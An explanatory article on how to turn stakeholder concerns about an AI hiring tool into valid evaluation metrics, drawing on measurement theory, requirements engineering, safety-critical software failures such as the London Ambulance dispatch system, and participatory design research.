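# Turning stakeholder concerns into evaluation metrics for AI deployments

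## The terms and steps between a concern and a metric

Evaluating an AI deployment means finding out what the system does where people use it and how it affects the people who run it, work with it or live with its decisions. These people have different concerns, and they rarely express them in measurable terms. Turning a concern into a metric takes several steps, and the terms for those steps come partly from software engineering and partly from social science.

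A hypothetical case from *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) illustrates the problem. A publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees plans to buy a tool to help it recruit Rail Operations Controllers, a safety-critical post, across 20 regions. It has many applications and little time to review them. An outside vendor markets the tool as a way to make shortlisting faster and more consistent. The tool scores and ranks applicants before interview, and it includes a chatbot that recruiters can question about a candidate, for instance when a rank surprises them or during a hiring meeting. Recruiters may accept a ranking, override it or escalate it. Holmes and colleagues caution that the case cannot stand in for observation of a real operator, so it can illustrate a method but cannot show that the method works.

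The operator's people have four concerns:

- Does the tool save staff time, or does it create rework for them?
- Are employees relying on it too much and losing critical skills?
- Does it shift liability onto frontline workers?
- Who consistently benefits from such systems, and who takes on new risks?

Holmes and colleagues file these under productivity, over-reliance, accountability, and fairness and equity. Those are labels, and an evaluator cannot measure a label.

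### Why a benchmark score does not settle them

The first numbers a buyer sees are likely to be benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators use to compare models. The Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 10% of the score depends on how accurately a model answers one set of 3,000 questions, and another 5% on how rarely it makes up answers to them.

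If the vendor switches the chatbot to a model that scores ten points higher, the chatbot might invent fewer facts about applicants, which could spare recruiters some checking. The score is therefore relevant to rework, but not to whether recruiters still read applications, whom the operator blames for a bad hire, or which applicants drop off the shortlist. The part of the tool that ranks applicants may not be a language model, in which case the index does not cover it.

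*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates first-order effects, a system's immediate outputs, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it, and third-order effects, the broader changes in society. Benchmarks measure first-order effects, but all four of the rail operator's concerns are about what happens after the output appears. For a question such as whether AI assistants improve the quality of work, Schwartz and colleagues turn to program evaluation, which studies a system with its users, in a laboratory or in the field. *Reality Check* is a position paper and reports no experiment, but its argument is enough here because a static benchmark contains no recruiters, so its results can't show how recruiters behave. Fieldwork is slower and more expensive, as the paper acknowledges, and a benchmark is still a sensible way to narrow down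 a list of models.

Holmes and colleagues doubt that a fairness score for the model would address even the last of the four concerns, because it is unclear whether measures of disparity in a model's outputs track who gains or loses in practice. Such measures also cover only the groups that someone chose to include. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop, records an example from Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools for race, ethnicity and sex. By Givens's account, when advocates asked why the law left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. A rail operator whose hiring tool passed such an audit would learn nothing from it about how the tool treats disabled applicants.

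### One concern, six terms

Turning the over-reliance concern into a number involves six terms. Another operator could reasonably choose different wording for the last column.

| Term | Meaning | In the rail example |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | A person or group that runs, uses or oversees a system, or that the system affects, whether or not they chose it | A hiring manager who depends on the recruiters' shortlists |
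| Concern | A harm or unmet need as a stakeholder puts it, before anyone has defined it precisely | "My recruiters lean on the tool and are losing their skills" |
| Requirement | A statement of what a system must do or avoid, written so that one can check whether it holds | A recruiter must read the whole application before accepting its rank |
| Construct | The property an evaluator wants to measure, once it has an explicit definition with boundaries | Over-reliance: accepting a wrong ranking that the recruiter's own reading of the application would have corrected |
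| Indicator | Something observable that an evaluator takes as evidence about a construct | A recruiter accepts a ranking that experienced controllers, reading the same application without seeing its rank, judge to be wrong |
| Metric | A rule that turns observations of indicators into a number or grade | Wrong rankings accepted, divided by all wrong rankings |

Usage of these terms varies between fields. *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) defines a stakeholder as anyone who influences a system's requirements or is affected by the system. This includes applicants who never agreed to have software rank them. The glossary defines "requirement" as a need that somebody perceives, a property the system must have, or a document that records either one. Using "concern" for the need and "requirement" for the checkable statement prevents much confusion.

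The manager's sentence contains two harms, reliance on the tool and loss of skill, and each needs its own construct. Recruiters can rely on the tool this month without having lost any skill, and any loss of skill would take longer to show. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling et al., 2026) takes a similar concern through the same stages for a school chatbot. Stakeholders fear over-reliance, which evaluators restate as teachers and students deferring their own judgement to the chatbot. The evaluators then test for changes in how people review content and hand over decisions.

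A plausible number can mislead when an indicator is turned into a metric. Holmes and colleagues list the frequency and direction of recruiters' overrides, and whether anyone records them, among the things the operator needs to find out. But the override rate, though an obvious choice of metric, doesn't show what share of the tool's errors recruiters accept. Suppose recruiters handle 1,000 rankings and override 20, correctly each time. If the tool ranked 25 applicants wrongly, recruiters accepted 5 of those errors, and the metric in the table is 5/25, or 20%. If it ranked 200 wrongly, they accepted 180, and the metric is 180/200, or 90%. The override rate is 2% in both cases. The metric in the table is better but still flawed, because it also counts errors accepted by recruiters who read the application carefully and made an honest mistake. Such flaws are problems of validity, the degree to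 which a metric measures the construct it is supposed to measure.

Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, offer a template that helps expose gaps: measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. For the rail operator, that might be the rate (amount) of over-reliance (concept) in decisions about wrongly ranked applicants (instances) during one year's controller recruitment in all 20 regions (population). To specify the population, an evaluator has to say whether a result from two busy regions applies to the other eighteen.

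### Define, build, apply, question

Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring things whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy and ideology, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their procedure. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in a political science journal in 2001. The first level, the *background concept*, is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The second, the *systematized concept*, or construct, is one explicit definition chosen from that range. The third level consists of *measurement instruments*, the procedures and materials that produce measurements, such as a classifier, instructions for human graders or a scoring rule. The fourth is the *measurements* themselves.

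Four processes connect the levels, and Wallach and colleagues explain them using the example of text that demeans social groups. In *systematization*, the evaluators choose which groups to consider, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopt a definition of demeaning text. Because the definition is still too loose to count anything with, they look in linguistics and social psychology for patterns that mark such text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator whose value is the number of times it occurs in an output, and the output's score is the sum of those values, though the evaluators have not yet decided who will do the counting.

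That decision is part of *operationalization*. The evaluators might hire sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned, or crowdworkers, who cost less but may need more training. They write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and they run pilots to catch disagreements. In *application*, they draw a sample of outputs and score it. *Interrogation* continues throughout, as they check whether the definition captures what matters in the background concept and whether the instrument follows the definition. The steps don't follow a strict order, because evaluators often go back and change the definition for reasons of cost and feasibility.

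For the rail operator, the same work would start with agreeing on what counts as over-reliance. The evaluators would then decide how the experienced controllers should re-read applications and how to extract recruiters' decisions from the software's logs. They would pick the regions and weeks to sample only after that.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both give only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding. They may well have disagreed about, for instance, whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. The resulting score may mix several ideas of stereotyping, and a reader cannot tell which. The same problem can arise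 with a model judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) therefore treats the written definition as a possible basis for the judge's guidelines.

### Who can argue with a definition

Keeping the definition separate from the instrument also lets more people challenge it. Every measurement of a disputed concept includes some meanings and leaves others out. When nobody writes the definition down, those choices exist only in the classifier, the scoring rules or the code, where, as *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) points out, only people with technical expertise can scrutinise them. Anyone who knows the subject can scrutinise a definition in ordinary language. In the demeaning-text example, a disabled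 person might object that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational". A rail controller could object that the operator's definition of a wrong ranking ignores skill in managing disruption, which Holmes and colleagues suspect the tool's selection criteria may miss.

Long workshops with stakeholders are hard to repeat for every new version of a system, so Nguyen and colleagues propose concentrating that effort on the definition. Evaluators can then apply the instrument at scale without convening the stakeholders again. The researchers tried this in six workshops with 23 participants, who largely agreed with an existing definition of "erasure", a harm to social groups, but found gaps in it and disputed some of its boundaries.

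The framework permits stakeholder participation but does not require it. Wallach and colleagues tell sceptical readers that they can use it without talking to anyone outside their team, but advise against this for high-stakes purposes. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University told the National Academies workshop that even projects that involve frontline workers rarely let them contribute meaningfully to the design of measures. Evaluators also revise definitions when an instrument proves too expensive, so stakeholders who approved one definition may end up with measurements of another unless somebody brings the change back to them.

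### The older discipline with the same problem

Software engineers faced many of these problems long before language models existed. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook's *Requirements Engineering*, a 2000 survey of the branch of software engineering with that name, describes the work as discovering a system's purpose by identifying stakeholders and their needs, and writing these down in a form that people can analyse, communicate and build from. The difficulties it lists would be familiar to anyone evaluating the hiring tool. Stakeholders may be numerous and scattered, their goals may conflict, and they may struggle to say what they want. The survey prefers the word "elicitation" to "capture", because "capture" suggests that requirements already exist and can be collected by asking the right questions. Requirements engineers, like evaluators, are also interested in what lies outside the machine. Pamela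 Zave, summarising her work with Michael Jackson on the foundations of the field, holds that only the environment matters when it comes to requirements. On that view, a requirement for the hiring tool concerns recruiters, applicants and the railway, and the vendor's code matters only as a means of meeting it.

So decades of evidence on how to find and record needs bear on AI evaluation, although requirements mainly guide people who are building something, and metrics are for judging something that already exists. Requirements are also used for judging in an acceptance test, which Glinz defines as a test of whether a system satisfies its requirements. Customers typically use these tests to decide whether to take delivery. A software team that finds an unmet requirement can usually change the software, but the rail operator is buying from a vendor and has little insight into how the tool ranks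 people. If 90% of wrong rankings get past its recruiters, the operator can change how they work, press the vendor for a fix, restrict the tool to a pilot or decline to use it.

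## What accidents and defects in safety-critical software show about requirements

An acceptance test will miss any harm that the requirements leave out. Engineers who build safety-critical software (software whose failure can injure or kill people) have studied its accidents and defects for decades, and many attribute a large share of them to wrong or missing requirements. This evidence gives evaluators good reason to distrust a list of requirements, but much weaker support for the percentages often quoted from it.

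### Two attempts to count causes

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is a booklet from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, about incidents in which control systems failed. They include a fatal crushing, an amputation, gas releases and a drilling rig that began to list. FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the breakdown by primary cause:

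| Primary cause | Share of 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

A specification sets out what the system must do. The 44% represents 15 incidents, so if another analyst classified three of them differently, the figure would fall to 35%. HSE also wrote the booklet to raise awareness, using cases in which people could have prevented obvious defects. Such cases are useful for teaching but may not be typical of control-system failures.

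*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) covers a larger and more uniform set of cases. Robyn Lutz, a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), studied 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 209 were safety-related (87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo), meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. She traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake that caused it, and then to the working practices that had made the mistake likely.

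In about half of the safety-related faults, 52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo, the software had the right function but performed it wrongly. In others, programmers had left out a necessary operation, often a check on whether incoming data were plausible, or had set a limit to the wrong value. The main human mistake behind all of these faults was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this sort involved a missing requirement.

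Faults also arose at interfaces, the points where software exchanges data or commands with other components. According to *Specification and analysis of system level inter-component communication*, which cites Lutz's study, 20% to 35% of the safety-related errors involved interfaces between software and hardware. The usual cause was poor communication between teams, typically software developers and systems engineers. Poor communication within a team was a much less common cause. Lutz therefore recommends, among other things, that teams talk to each other informally, even when each builds a separate part of the system.

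Errors unrelated to safety more often came from the design stage. Testing caught all the errors in the study, so testers do sometimes catch missing requirements, but Lutz was concerned that so many dangerous errors had lasted until testing.

### The London ambulance dispatch system

The London Ambulance Service introduced a computerised dispatch system in October 1992 and abandoned full use of it within two days. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes in unusual detail how the requirements came about.

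The Service took 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day. Control-room staff recorded each one on a paper form, a conveyor belt carried the forms across the room, and allocators chose an ambulance using radio reports and their own sense of where the vehicles were. National standards allowed three minutes for the whole process. Managers wanted a computer to choose the ambulance in all but the most complex cases, which no other British emergency service had attempted.

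A small team under the Director of Support Services wrote the requirements between autumn 1990 and February 1991, and a contract analyst did most of the work. Ambulance crews had little involvement and were not consulted much about the new way of working the system would impose. The managers were not entirely responsible for this, because they had invited union representatives to take part, but industrial relations were poor and the unions did not at first want their members involved. The resulting document was detailed and prescriptive, so vagueness was not its main fault.

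The system had to know where every ambulance was and whether it was free. Tracking equipment supplied the location, but crews had to report their status by pressing the right buttons in the right order on a terminal in the vehicle. The inquiry team concluded that the system needed near-perfect information at all times and that the project team had not appreciated what would happen without it. Managers also assumed that the software would end the local custom of crews and stations deciding for themselves which vehicle to send. The custom continued, so the ambulance on the road was sometimes not the one in the computer's records.

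The same kind of system serves as an example for van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*. They write one of its goals in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold at different times. In slightly simplified form:

Responded(call) ∧ About(call, incident) ⇒ ◊≤3 min ∃ ambulance: Mobilized(ambulance, incident) ∧ ●[Available(ambulance) ∧ TimeDist(ambulance, incident) ≤ 11 min]

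In words, the goal is that within three minutes of responding to a call about an incident, staff mobilise an ambulance that was available and no more than 11 minutes away just before they mobilised it. "Available" and "TimeDist" refer to the real ambulance, but the dispatch software could use only its own records, so the goal could not be met whenever those records were badly wrong.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier distinguish a requirement, for which the software is responsible, from an assumption, which depends on people or devices around it and which generally nobody can enforce. They argue that first drafts of both tend to be too ideal. They propose identifying each goal's *obstacles*, the undesirable but possible conditions that would keep it from being met, such as an imprecise location. Designers can then weaken the goal, add another to deal with the obstacle, or give the task to someone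 else.

London's managers had plenty of warning from partial trials in the first nine months of 1992. Crews' status reports were often incomplete, radio channels became overloaded at shift changes, and an error in a formula hid every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. The inquiry team thought testers could have included a realistic number of such failures in an automated test script, but it found no evidence that anyone had.

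At 07:00 on 26 October the system went live across the whole of London. Staff sat in unfamiliar positions, had no paper backup and used only the ambulances the computer proposed. They coped while the load was light. As incidents mounted, the computer lost track of more vehicles, sent several to the same incident and passed over closer vehicles. Exception messages, which flagged discrepancies for staff to resolve, appeared faster than staff could clear them. The backlog slowed the system, and messages scrolled off the top of the screens. Callers still waiting for help rang again, and the average time to answer a call peaked at about ten minutes. Yet on both days the Service carried fewer emergency patients than its daily average for October.

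The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* described calls that disappeared and ambulances that took several hours to arrive. The chairman of the ambulance board resigned as the inquiry published its findings. Newspapers had linked the breakdown to patients' deaths, but no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

The inquiry team found that on those two days the computer "did what it had been designed to do". It did crash on 4 November, but for an unrelated reason, and consulting the crews would not have prevented it. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time the system mobilised a vehicle, and after three weeks none was left.

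### Johnson and Holloway's objection

Cases like London's have encouraged the view that most serious software failures begin with requirements. Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*, accept that requirements matter but dispute how researchers and accident investigators conclude that they cause most of these failures.

Johnson and Holloway compare two large studies of bug reports. Vinter examined more than 1,000 reports from seven projects and attributed 24% to requirements. Beizer examined more than 16,000 from major projects funded by the US government and attributed 8%. Johnson and Holloway think it unlikely that the government's contractors were so much better at requirements. They attribute the difference to how the bugs were classified, since Beizer used several dozen categories and Vinter used nine.

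That is plausible, though they did not re-sort either set of reports to check. More categories need not shrink a share, because an analyst can add the subcategories back together. The boundaries between categories probably matter more. Vinter put another 25% of reports under "functionality", and a fault in what the software does is easily mistaken for a fault in what somebody asked it to do. Within his requirements group, 19% of reports concerned missing constraints and 48% were misunderstandings, typically disagreements over what a requirement meant, so writing a requirement down does not guarantee that its readers agree on it.

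Analysts can classify the same accident differently, as they did with Ariane 5, the European rocket lost on its maiden flight in 1996. The software converted a number into a format too small to hold it, which disrupted the navigation system. Peter Ladkin, in an analysis that Johnson and Holloway quote, called this a requirements error. The program met the requirements of the earlier Ariane 4, but nobody had transferred those requirements to the specification for Ariane 5, which flew differently. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop reports that NASA teams classed it as a traditional programming error when they sorted 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023. Both classifications are reasonable, so the number of requirements failures in a study depends partly on which one the analyst chooses.

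The figures that Johnson and Holloway attribute to HSE do not match HSE's own. Their breakdown gives 40% for requirements, 26% for hardware failures, 17% for "system use", 11% for software bugs and 6% for maintenance. HSE's categories instead follow the stages of a system's life, with 44% for inadequate specification. A revision between editions cannot explain the difference, because HSE states that the analysis has not changed since the first edition in 1995. The 44% is the figure to use, but cautiously, because it is based on only 34 incidents.

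The most dramatic figure in circulation, that requirements errors cause over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems, has the least evidence. Ladkin mentioned it in passing, "according to a JPL study that has become folklore". Johnson and Holloway cite the claim as a sweeping generalisation and warn against diagnoses based on earlier work that lacks firm observations. Lutz's study came from JPL, but it could not support the claim because it examined errors that testers caught, not failures in service.

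Their other main criticism is hindsight bias. After an accident, an investigator may reason that the engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, so somebody must have failed to identify a requirement. This reasoning would make almost any accident a requirements failure. It also leads people to claim that a favoured technique would have prevented the accident, which is very hard to prove, and many researchers have an interest in promoting a technique. The same doubt applies to Van Lamsweerde and Letier's method, because they tried it on a real system whose failures others had already described in print, and it is easier to identify obstacles then than beforehand.

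#### The engine controller

Johnson and Holloway illustrate the danger with an incident near Launceston, Australia, in October 2002. About three minutes after a Boeing 717 went to full power for take-off, fuel stopped flowing to its right engine. The engine's electronic controller had two channels, so that one could take over if the other failed, but both had failed. The controller cut power to a fuel valve, which sprang shut. The crew had no warning but landed safely on the other engine.

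In one channel, a routine integrity check failed because some bits in an unused part of memory had flipped from one to zero. It is unclear from the evidence whether the mistake was in the requirements, the detailed design or the verification. It looks like a requirements problem, because the programmers had made a wrong assumption about the conditions in which their software would run. But how to fill unused memory could equally be a matter of detailed design. The system may also have already had a requirement to withstand flipped bits, in which case the failure was in checking the design against it.

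The other channel had cracked solder joints at five resistors. Both channels used the same type of resistor pack, so repeated heating and cooling could damage both, making the backup less independent than it seemed. Investigating only the memory problem would have missed this. About three weeks later, the same aircraft lost power in its left engine, even though the regulator had ordered daily reviews of its fault codes. The manufacturer eventually changed the memory pattern, the fault alerts and how the resistors were attached. None of the recommendations after the incident dealt directly with how engineers should establish requirements.

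### How much survives

Johnson and Holloway acknowledge that they analysed only one accident in detail, and that Vinter and Beizer counted bugs, most of which never cause accidents. They also accept that Vinter's work shows that requirements are an important source of bugs. Their objection undermines the precision of the claim but does not refute a more modest version.

The 8%, 24% and 44% cannot be averaged or ranked because they describe different things under different schemes. All of these studies also begin with failures or defects, a weakness that Johnson and Holloway do not emphasize. Software that has run safely for years presumably had missing requirements too, and without a count of those, we cannot tell how much a missing requirement raises the risk of an accident.

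Lutz's comparison between safety-related and other errors is more reliable than any of the percentages, because she classified both groups with the same scheme. A broad definition of "requirements error" should therefore have inflated the counts in both. Among faults in the software's functions, she linked the safety-related ones to vague or unsystematic specifications more than twice as often as the others. However, her study covered only two spacecraft, and knowing which errors were dangerous could have influenced how she classified them.

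Prokop's more recent data offer qualified support for this. Extra code could have averted the problem in 40% of the 55 incidents. She writes that missing code could be equated with missing requirements, but she doubts that requirements in practice are ever detailed enough to prevent many of these errors. Her example is the F-22 fighter, whose software failed in 2007 on its first deployment across the international date line. A requirement about the date line might have prevented the failure, but a realistic test flight might have been a better way to find the problem. She also concedes that missing code is much easier to identify after a mishap than before it.

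London is the best answer to the charge of hindsight, because there was evidence before the launch that crews and equipment would sometimes supply bad data. Some unsuccessful bidders had questioned whether the radio system could carry the load, and months of trials had produced wrong locations and missing status reports.

Leaving out the crews was one of several causes of the failure, and listening to them might not have saved the system. The inquiry team believed that no software company could have delivered a workable system of that scope in the time allowed. The Service had accepted the lowest bid, some £700,000 below the next, and the system went live with 81 reported problems unresolved.

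### A test can share the system's blind spot

An evaluator can use this evidence without knowing what share of accidents begins with requirements, because it shows that a system can meet its specification and still do harm, as London's did. Prokop asks how testers can discover what is missing if they test software only against its requirements, or test only the code that exists.

The rail operator could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose its managers and the vendor agree on a list of skills for controllers without asking the controllers, who would have added managing disruption. The evaluators then check whether the tool ranks applicants correctly against that list. Because the expert graders use the same list, the tool might agree with them 95% of the time and still rank the applicants who are best in a crisis too low. A larger sample would make the 95% estimate more precise but wouldn't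 reveal the missing skill.

Hiring a second team of evaluators may not help if both teams start from the same document. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant and colleagues in which programmers wrote several versions of a program from one specification. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Prokop concludes that a backup system should start from different requirements, and that the separation should continue through testing. Similarly, at least one set of the rail operator's tests should come from people who did not help write the purchase specification, such as controllers and rejected applicants. Applying the experiment to evaluators is an inference, since it studied programs, but evaluators are unlikely to test for a skill that none of their documents mentions.

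Evaluators should test assumptions separately. If the hiring tool is designed for complete applications in a standard format, they can find out how often the 20 regions supply something else and include such applications in the test set at the same rate. London's testers could have done the same with faulty locations. Evaluators should also test the assumption that recruiters will catch the tool's mistakes. During London's trials, staff had paper records and could override the computer's suggestions. At the final launch, they no longer had the paper, worked from different positions in the room and found errors harder to spot. A pilot in which recruiters have an hour for each application would be weak evidence of how well they catch mistakes when they have five minutes.

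Prokop recommends testing under conditions as close as possible to real use, and with deliberately abnormal inputs. Such tests can expose requirements that nobody thought to write down, but only in situations the testers manage to create. Her teams judged that 16% of the incidents arose from things nobody could reasonably have known in advance, and *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) describes engineers who were still discovering requirements after deployment. London's crews, by contrast, already knew how they chose their vehicles. Accident reports can establish that nobody learned this from the crews in time, but comparing ways of asking them requires experiments on interview technique.

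## Deciding whose concerns count

An evaluator has to decide which people to interview before choosing how to interview them. London's managers knew about the ambulance crews but wrote the requirements largely without their input. A team can also leave out a group because no one on the team thought of it. In both cases, the group's concerns are unlikely to become metrics.

### Three ways to find stakeholders

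The quickest way to decide whose concerns count is to work from a list of roles. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses six: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and impacted communities. At the rail operator, the executive who approves the purchase is a leader, the vendor employs the developers, and recruiters are end-users. The list is weakest on impacted communities, which include anyone the system affects directly or indirectly, along with their advocates. This puts a rejected applicant in the same group as a passenger on a badly managed line.

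Tracing decisions separates them. The evaluator lists each decision that the tool influences and works out who supplies information for it, who makes it and who bears the result. For the hiring tool, this might produce the following:

- The ranking influences which applications recruiters read, so it affects the applicants whose applications they never open.
- The chatbot's answers influence what hiring managers hear about a candidate in a meeting.
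- A decision to override a ranking affects the recruiter, who may later have to justify it.
- The final choice affects the controllers who will share shifts with the new recruit, and the drivers, track workers and passengers who depend on that person's judgement.

Examining the steps before the ranking also reveals people who are never ranked. Someone who gives up on the application form because it does not work with a screen reader may leave no record.

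The third way is to ask known stakeholders to name others. A recruiter might name the training manager who has to bring weak recruits up to standard, and the training manager might name the controllers who mentor them. This can reveal informal work that organisation charts don't show. But people name people they know, and recruiters don't know the applicants the tool filtered out. Some of the first people asked therefore need to be from outside the company, such as from a trade union or a disability organisation.

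Evaluators can also easily miss applicants whom no human has seen when measuring over-reliance. Suppose 400 people apply and recruiters open only the 40 highest-ranked applications. The expert controllers find 10 wrong rankings among those 40, of which recruiters accepted 2, so the over-reliance metric is 20%. If another 30 applicants below the cut had wrong rankings, recruiters accepted them all by default, and the metric should be 32 of the 40 wrong rankings, or 80%. An evaluator who samples only the opened applications will report 20%.

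### The evidence on these methods is thin

Pacheco and Garcia (2012), in *A systematic literature review of stakeholder identification methods in requirements elicitation*, started with about 980 references and kept 47 studies, published between 1993 and 2011. Forty of them described ways to identify stakeholders:

- Six only listed possible stakeholders, such as customers, suppliers and maintenance staff.
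- Twenty-three studied how stakeholders interact with each other and with the system. Most of these used a context diagram to show what happens in the system, while others began with one principal stakeholder and worked outwards.
- Eleven assessed stakeholders, mainly by the priority of their interests in the project.

Most of the studies had not validated their methods, so Pacheco and Garcia could not analyse how the methods affected requirements. They classed 90% of the studies as empirical, but relied on each study's own description of its method. Only two studies dealt with the consequences of identifying the wrong people. Including somebody with no real stake can add a requirement that meets no need, and missing somebody who has one leaves the requirements incomplete. This reasoning is sensible, but an evaluator cannot use it to estimate how often either mistake happens or how much harm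 it does.

The review does not test the practice of asking stakeholders to name others, although it notes that research had been moving towards social networks since 2008. It found that the main industry standards gave examples of stakeholders without explaining how to find them all. Pacheco and Garcia suspect that teams neglect identifying stakeholders because the answer seems obvious (the client, the users and the developers), or because sources of opinion that are easier to reach cause less conflict in the short term.

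There is no evidence that one method works better than the others, so the rail operator should probably use all three and compare the lists. If a group appears on only one list, that is a reason to look harder for similar groups.

### The ethical matrix

A list of stakeholders does not show what each of them stands to lose. The ethical matrix is a table for working that out. The bioethicist Ben Mepham developed it in the 1990s to assess food and farming technologies, with interest groups in the rows and ethical principles in the columns. For evaluating an AI system, it helps to put the system's behaviours in the columns instead, because an evaluator can observe a behaviour. Each cell then holds the concern that one group has about one behaviour. A first draft for the hiring tool might look like this:

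| Stakeholder | Tool ranks applicants | Chatbot answers questions about a candidate | Software logs overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | Extra work when a rank looks wrong | Time spent checking invented facts | Blame for an override that turns out badly |
| Applicants below the cut | Rejection before anyone reads the application | A false answer that they never see and cannot correct | |
| Disabled applicants | A lower score because of a career gap for treatment | Guesses about their health | |
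| Serving controllers | New colleagues who cannot manage disruption | | |
| Passengers and track workers | Unsafe decisions by someone the tool ranked too high | | |

The blank cells are useful because the evaluator has to find out whether a group has no concern or nobody has asked. Passengers, for example, have an interest in the override log that is easy to miss. In an accident inquiry, the log could show that a recruiter had doubts about the controller on duty.

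Disabled applicants have their own row because their concerns would be overlooked in a general row for applicants. Rows could be split further, but each new row adds a cell to fill for every behaviour. The matrix also does not specify how much weight each group should get.

If a manager completed this table alone, the table would show the manager's guesses about other people's concerns in the same way as concerns those people had expressed. Evaluators can guard against this by noting the source of each entry, such as an interview, a complaint or a guess.

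### Two reasons to let people take part

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) distinguishes two motives for involving stakeholders. The instrumental motive is that participation leads to better results. The normative motive is that people a technology may affect ought to have a say in it, whatever the results.

The two motives often lead to the same decisions, but they differ on when to stop consulting people. Suppose ten interviews with rejected applicants add no new concerns to the matrix. Someone with only the instrumental motive can reasonably end the interviews and spend the money on a larger test. Someone with the normative motive would object that the applicants still have no influence over what the operator measures. The instrumental motive is also less clear than it sounds, because a "better" result can mean more profit or legitimacy for the designers, as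 Delgado and colleagues point out.

There is some evidence for the instrumental case. Nguyen and colleagues ran workshops that revealed gaps in a definition specialists had already written. A company that Kim and colleagues studied built a document-tagging tool without adequately consulting the employees meant to use it. Employees responded badly to the tool in testing, and the company never deployed it. But the tool is a single example reconstructed afterwards, and finding gaps in a definition does not prove that the corrected metric leads to better decisions.

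### How much participation is only consultation

Delgado and colleagues described participation along four dimensions, drawing on nine traditions, including participatory design and deliberative democracy. They then applied the dimensions to 80 research papers on AI projects that reported using participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

| Dimension | The choice for the hiring tool | What the 80 projects did |
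|---|---|---|
| Why is participation needed? | Better metrics, a right to a say, or both | All aimed to improve the user experience; 8 involved stakeholders in shaping the system's scope and purpose |
| What is on the table? | The chatbot's wording, the scoring of applicants, or whether to buy the tool | All let stakeholders shape the user interface; 8 allowed input into the design of the model |
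| Who is involved? | Which applicants take part, and who selects them | Project leads chose the participants in 74; community stakeholders took part throughout in 3 |
| What form does participation take? | A survey, a workshop or a seat on the steering group | 68 elicited preferences or values, and 57 of those engaged with stakeholders only once |

Along each dimension, stakeholders can participate in one of four modes: *consultation*, *inclusion*, *collaboration*, or *ownership* of the process. The rail operator would be consulting applicants if it wrote a list of harms and asked them to rank the harms, including them if it discussed the list with them, and collaborating with them if they drafted the metrics together. Under ownership, applicants would help decide how the evaluation runs as well as what it measures.

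Delgado and colleagues conclude that most projects only consult stakeholders. None of the 80 projects let stakeholders rule out AI, but this is partly because the search was for papers about designing AI systems. A project in which stakeholders rejected AI at the outset would probably not have appeared. The researchers also searched computing venues, so the findings may not hold for commercial deployments. Still, the sampling does not easily explain the figures on who chose the participants and how often anyone spoke to them.

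Consultation serves evaluators especially poorly when the options are fixed in advance. Applicants asked to rank ten harms can't add an eleventh, so any harm missing from the list will stay missing, however many people take part. Adding an open question would help if someone has the authority to change the metrics in response.

### The reply from cost and scale

Most of the researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed wanted more participation than they achieved. They blamed deadlines, funding, management targets and, in the public sector, legal limits on who could take part. One said full participation would require people to come to the office and make every decision with the team, leaving them no life outside it. The same researcher admitted "participatory" often meant two hours but argued this was better than nothing. Another worked on a platform with hundreds of thousands of members,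 but only a few hundred were available for matching at any time, so the group whose preferences mattered kept changing.

*To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a crisis-reporting project in Malawi where the costs of travel, translation and payments to participants exceeded typical AI development budgets. The piece still argues for giving communities authority over a system after its launch, partly because people may reject a system they did not help run.

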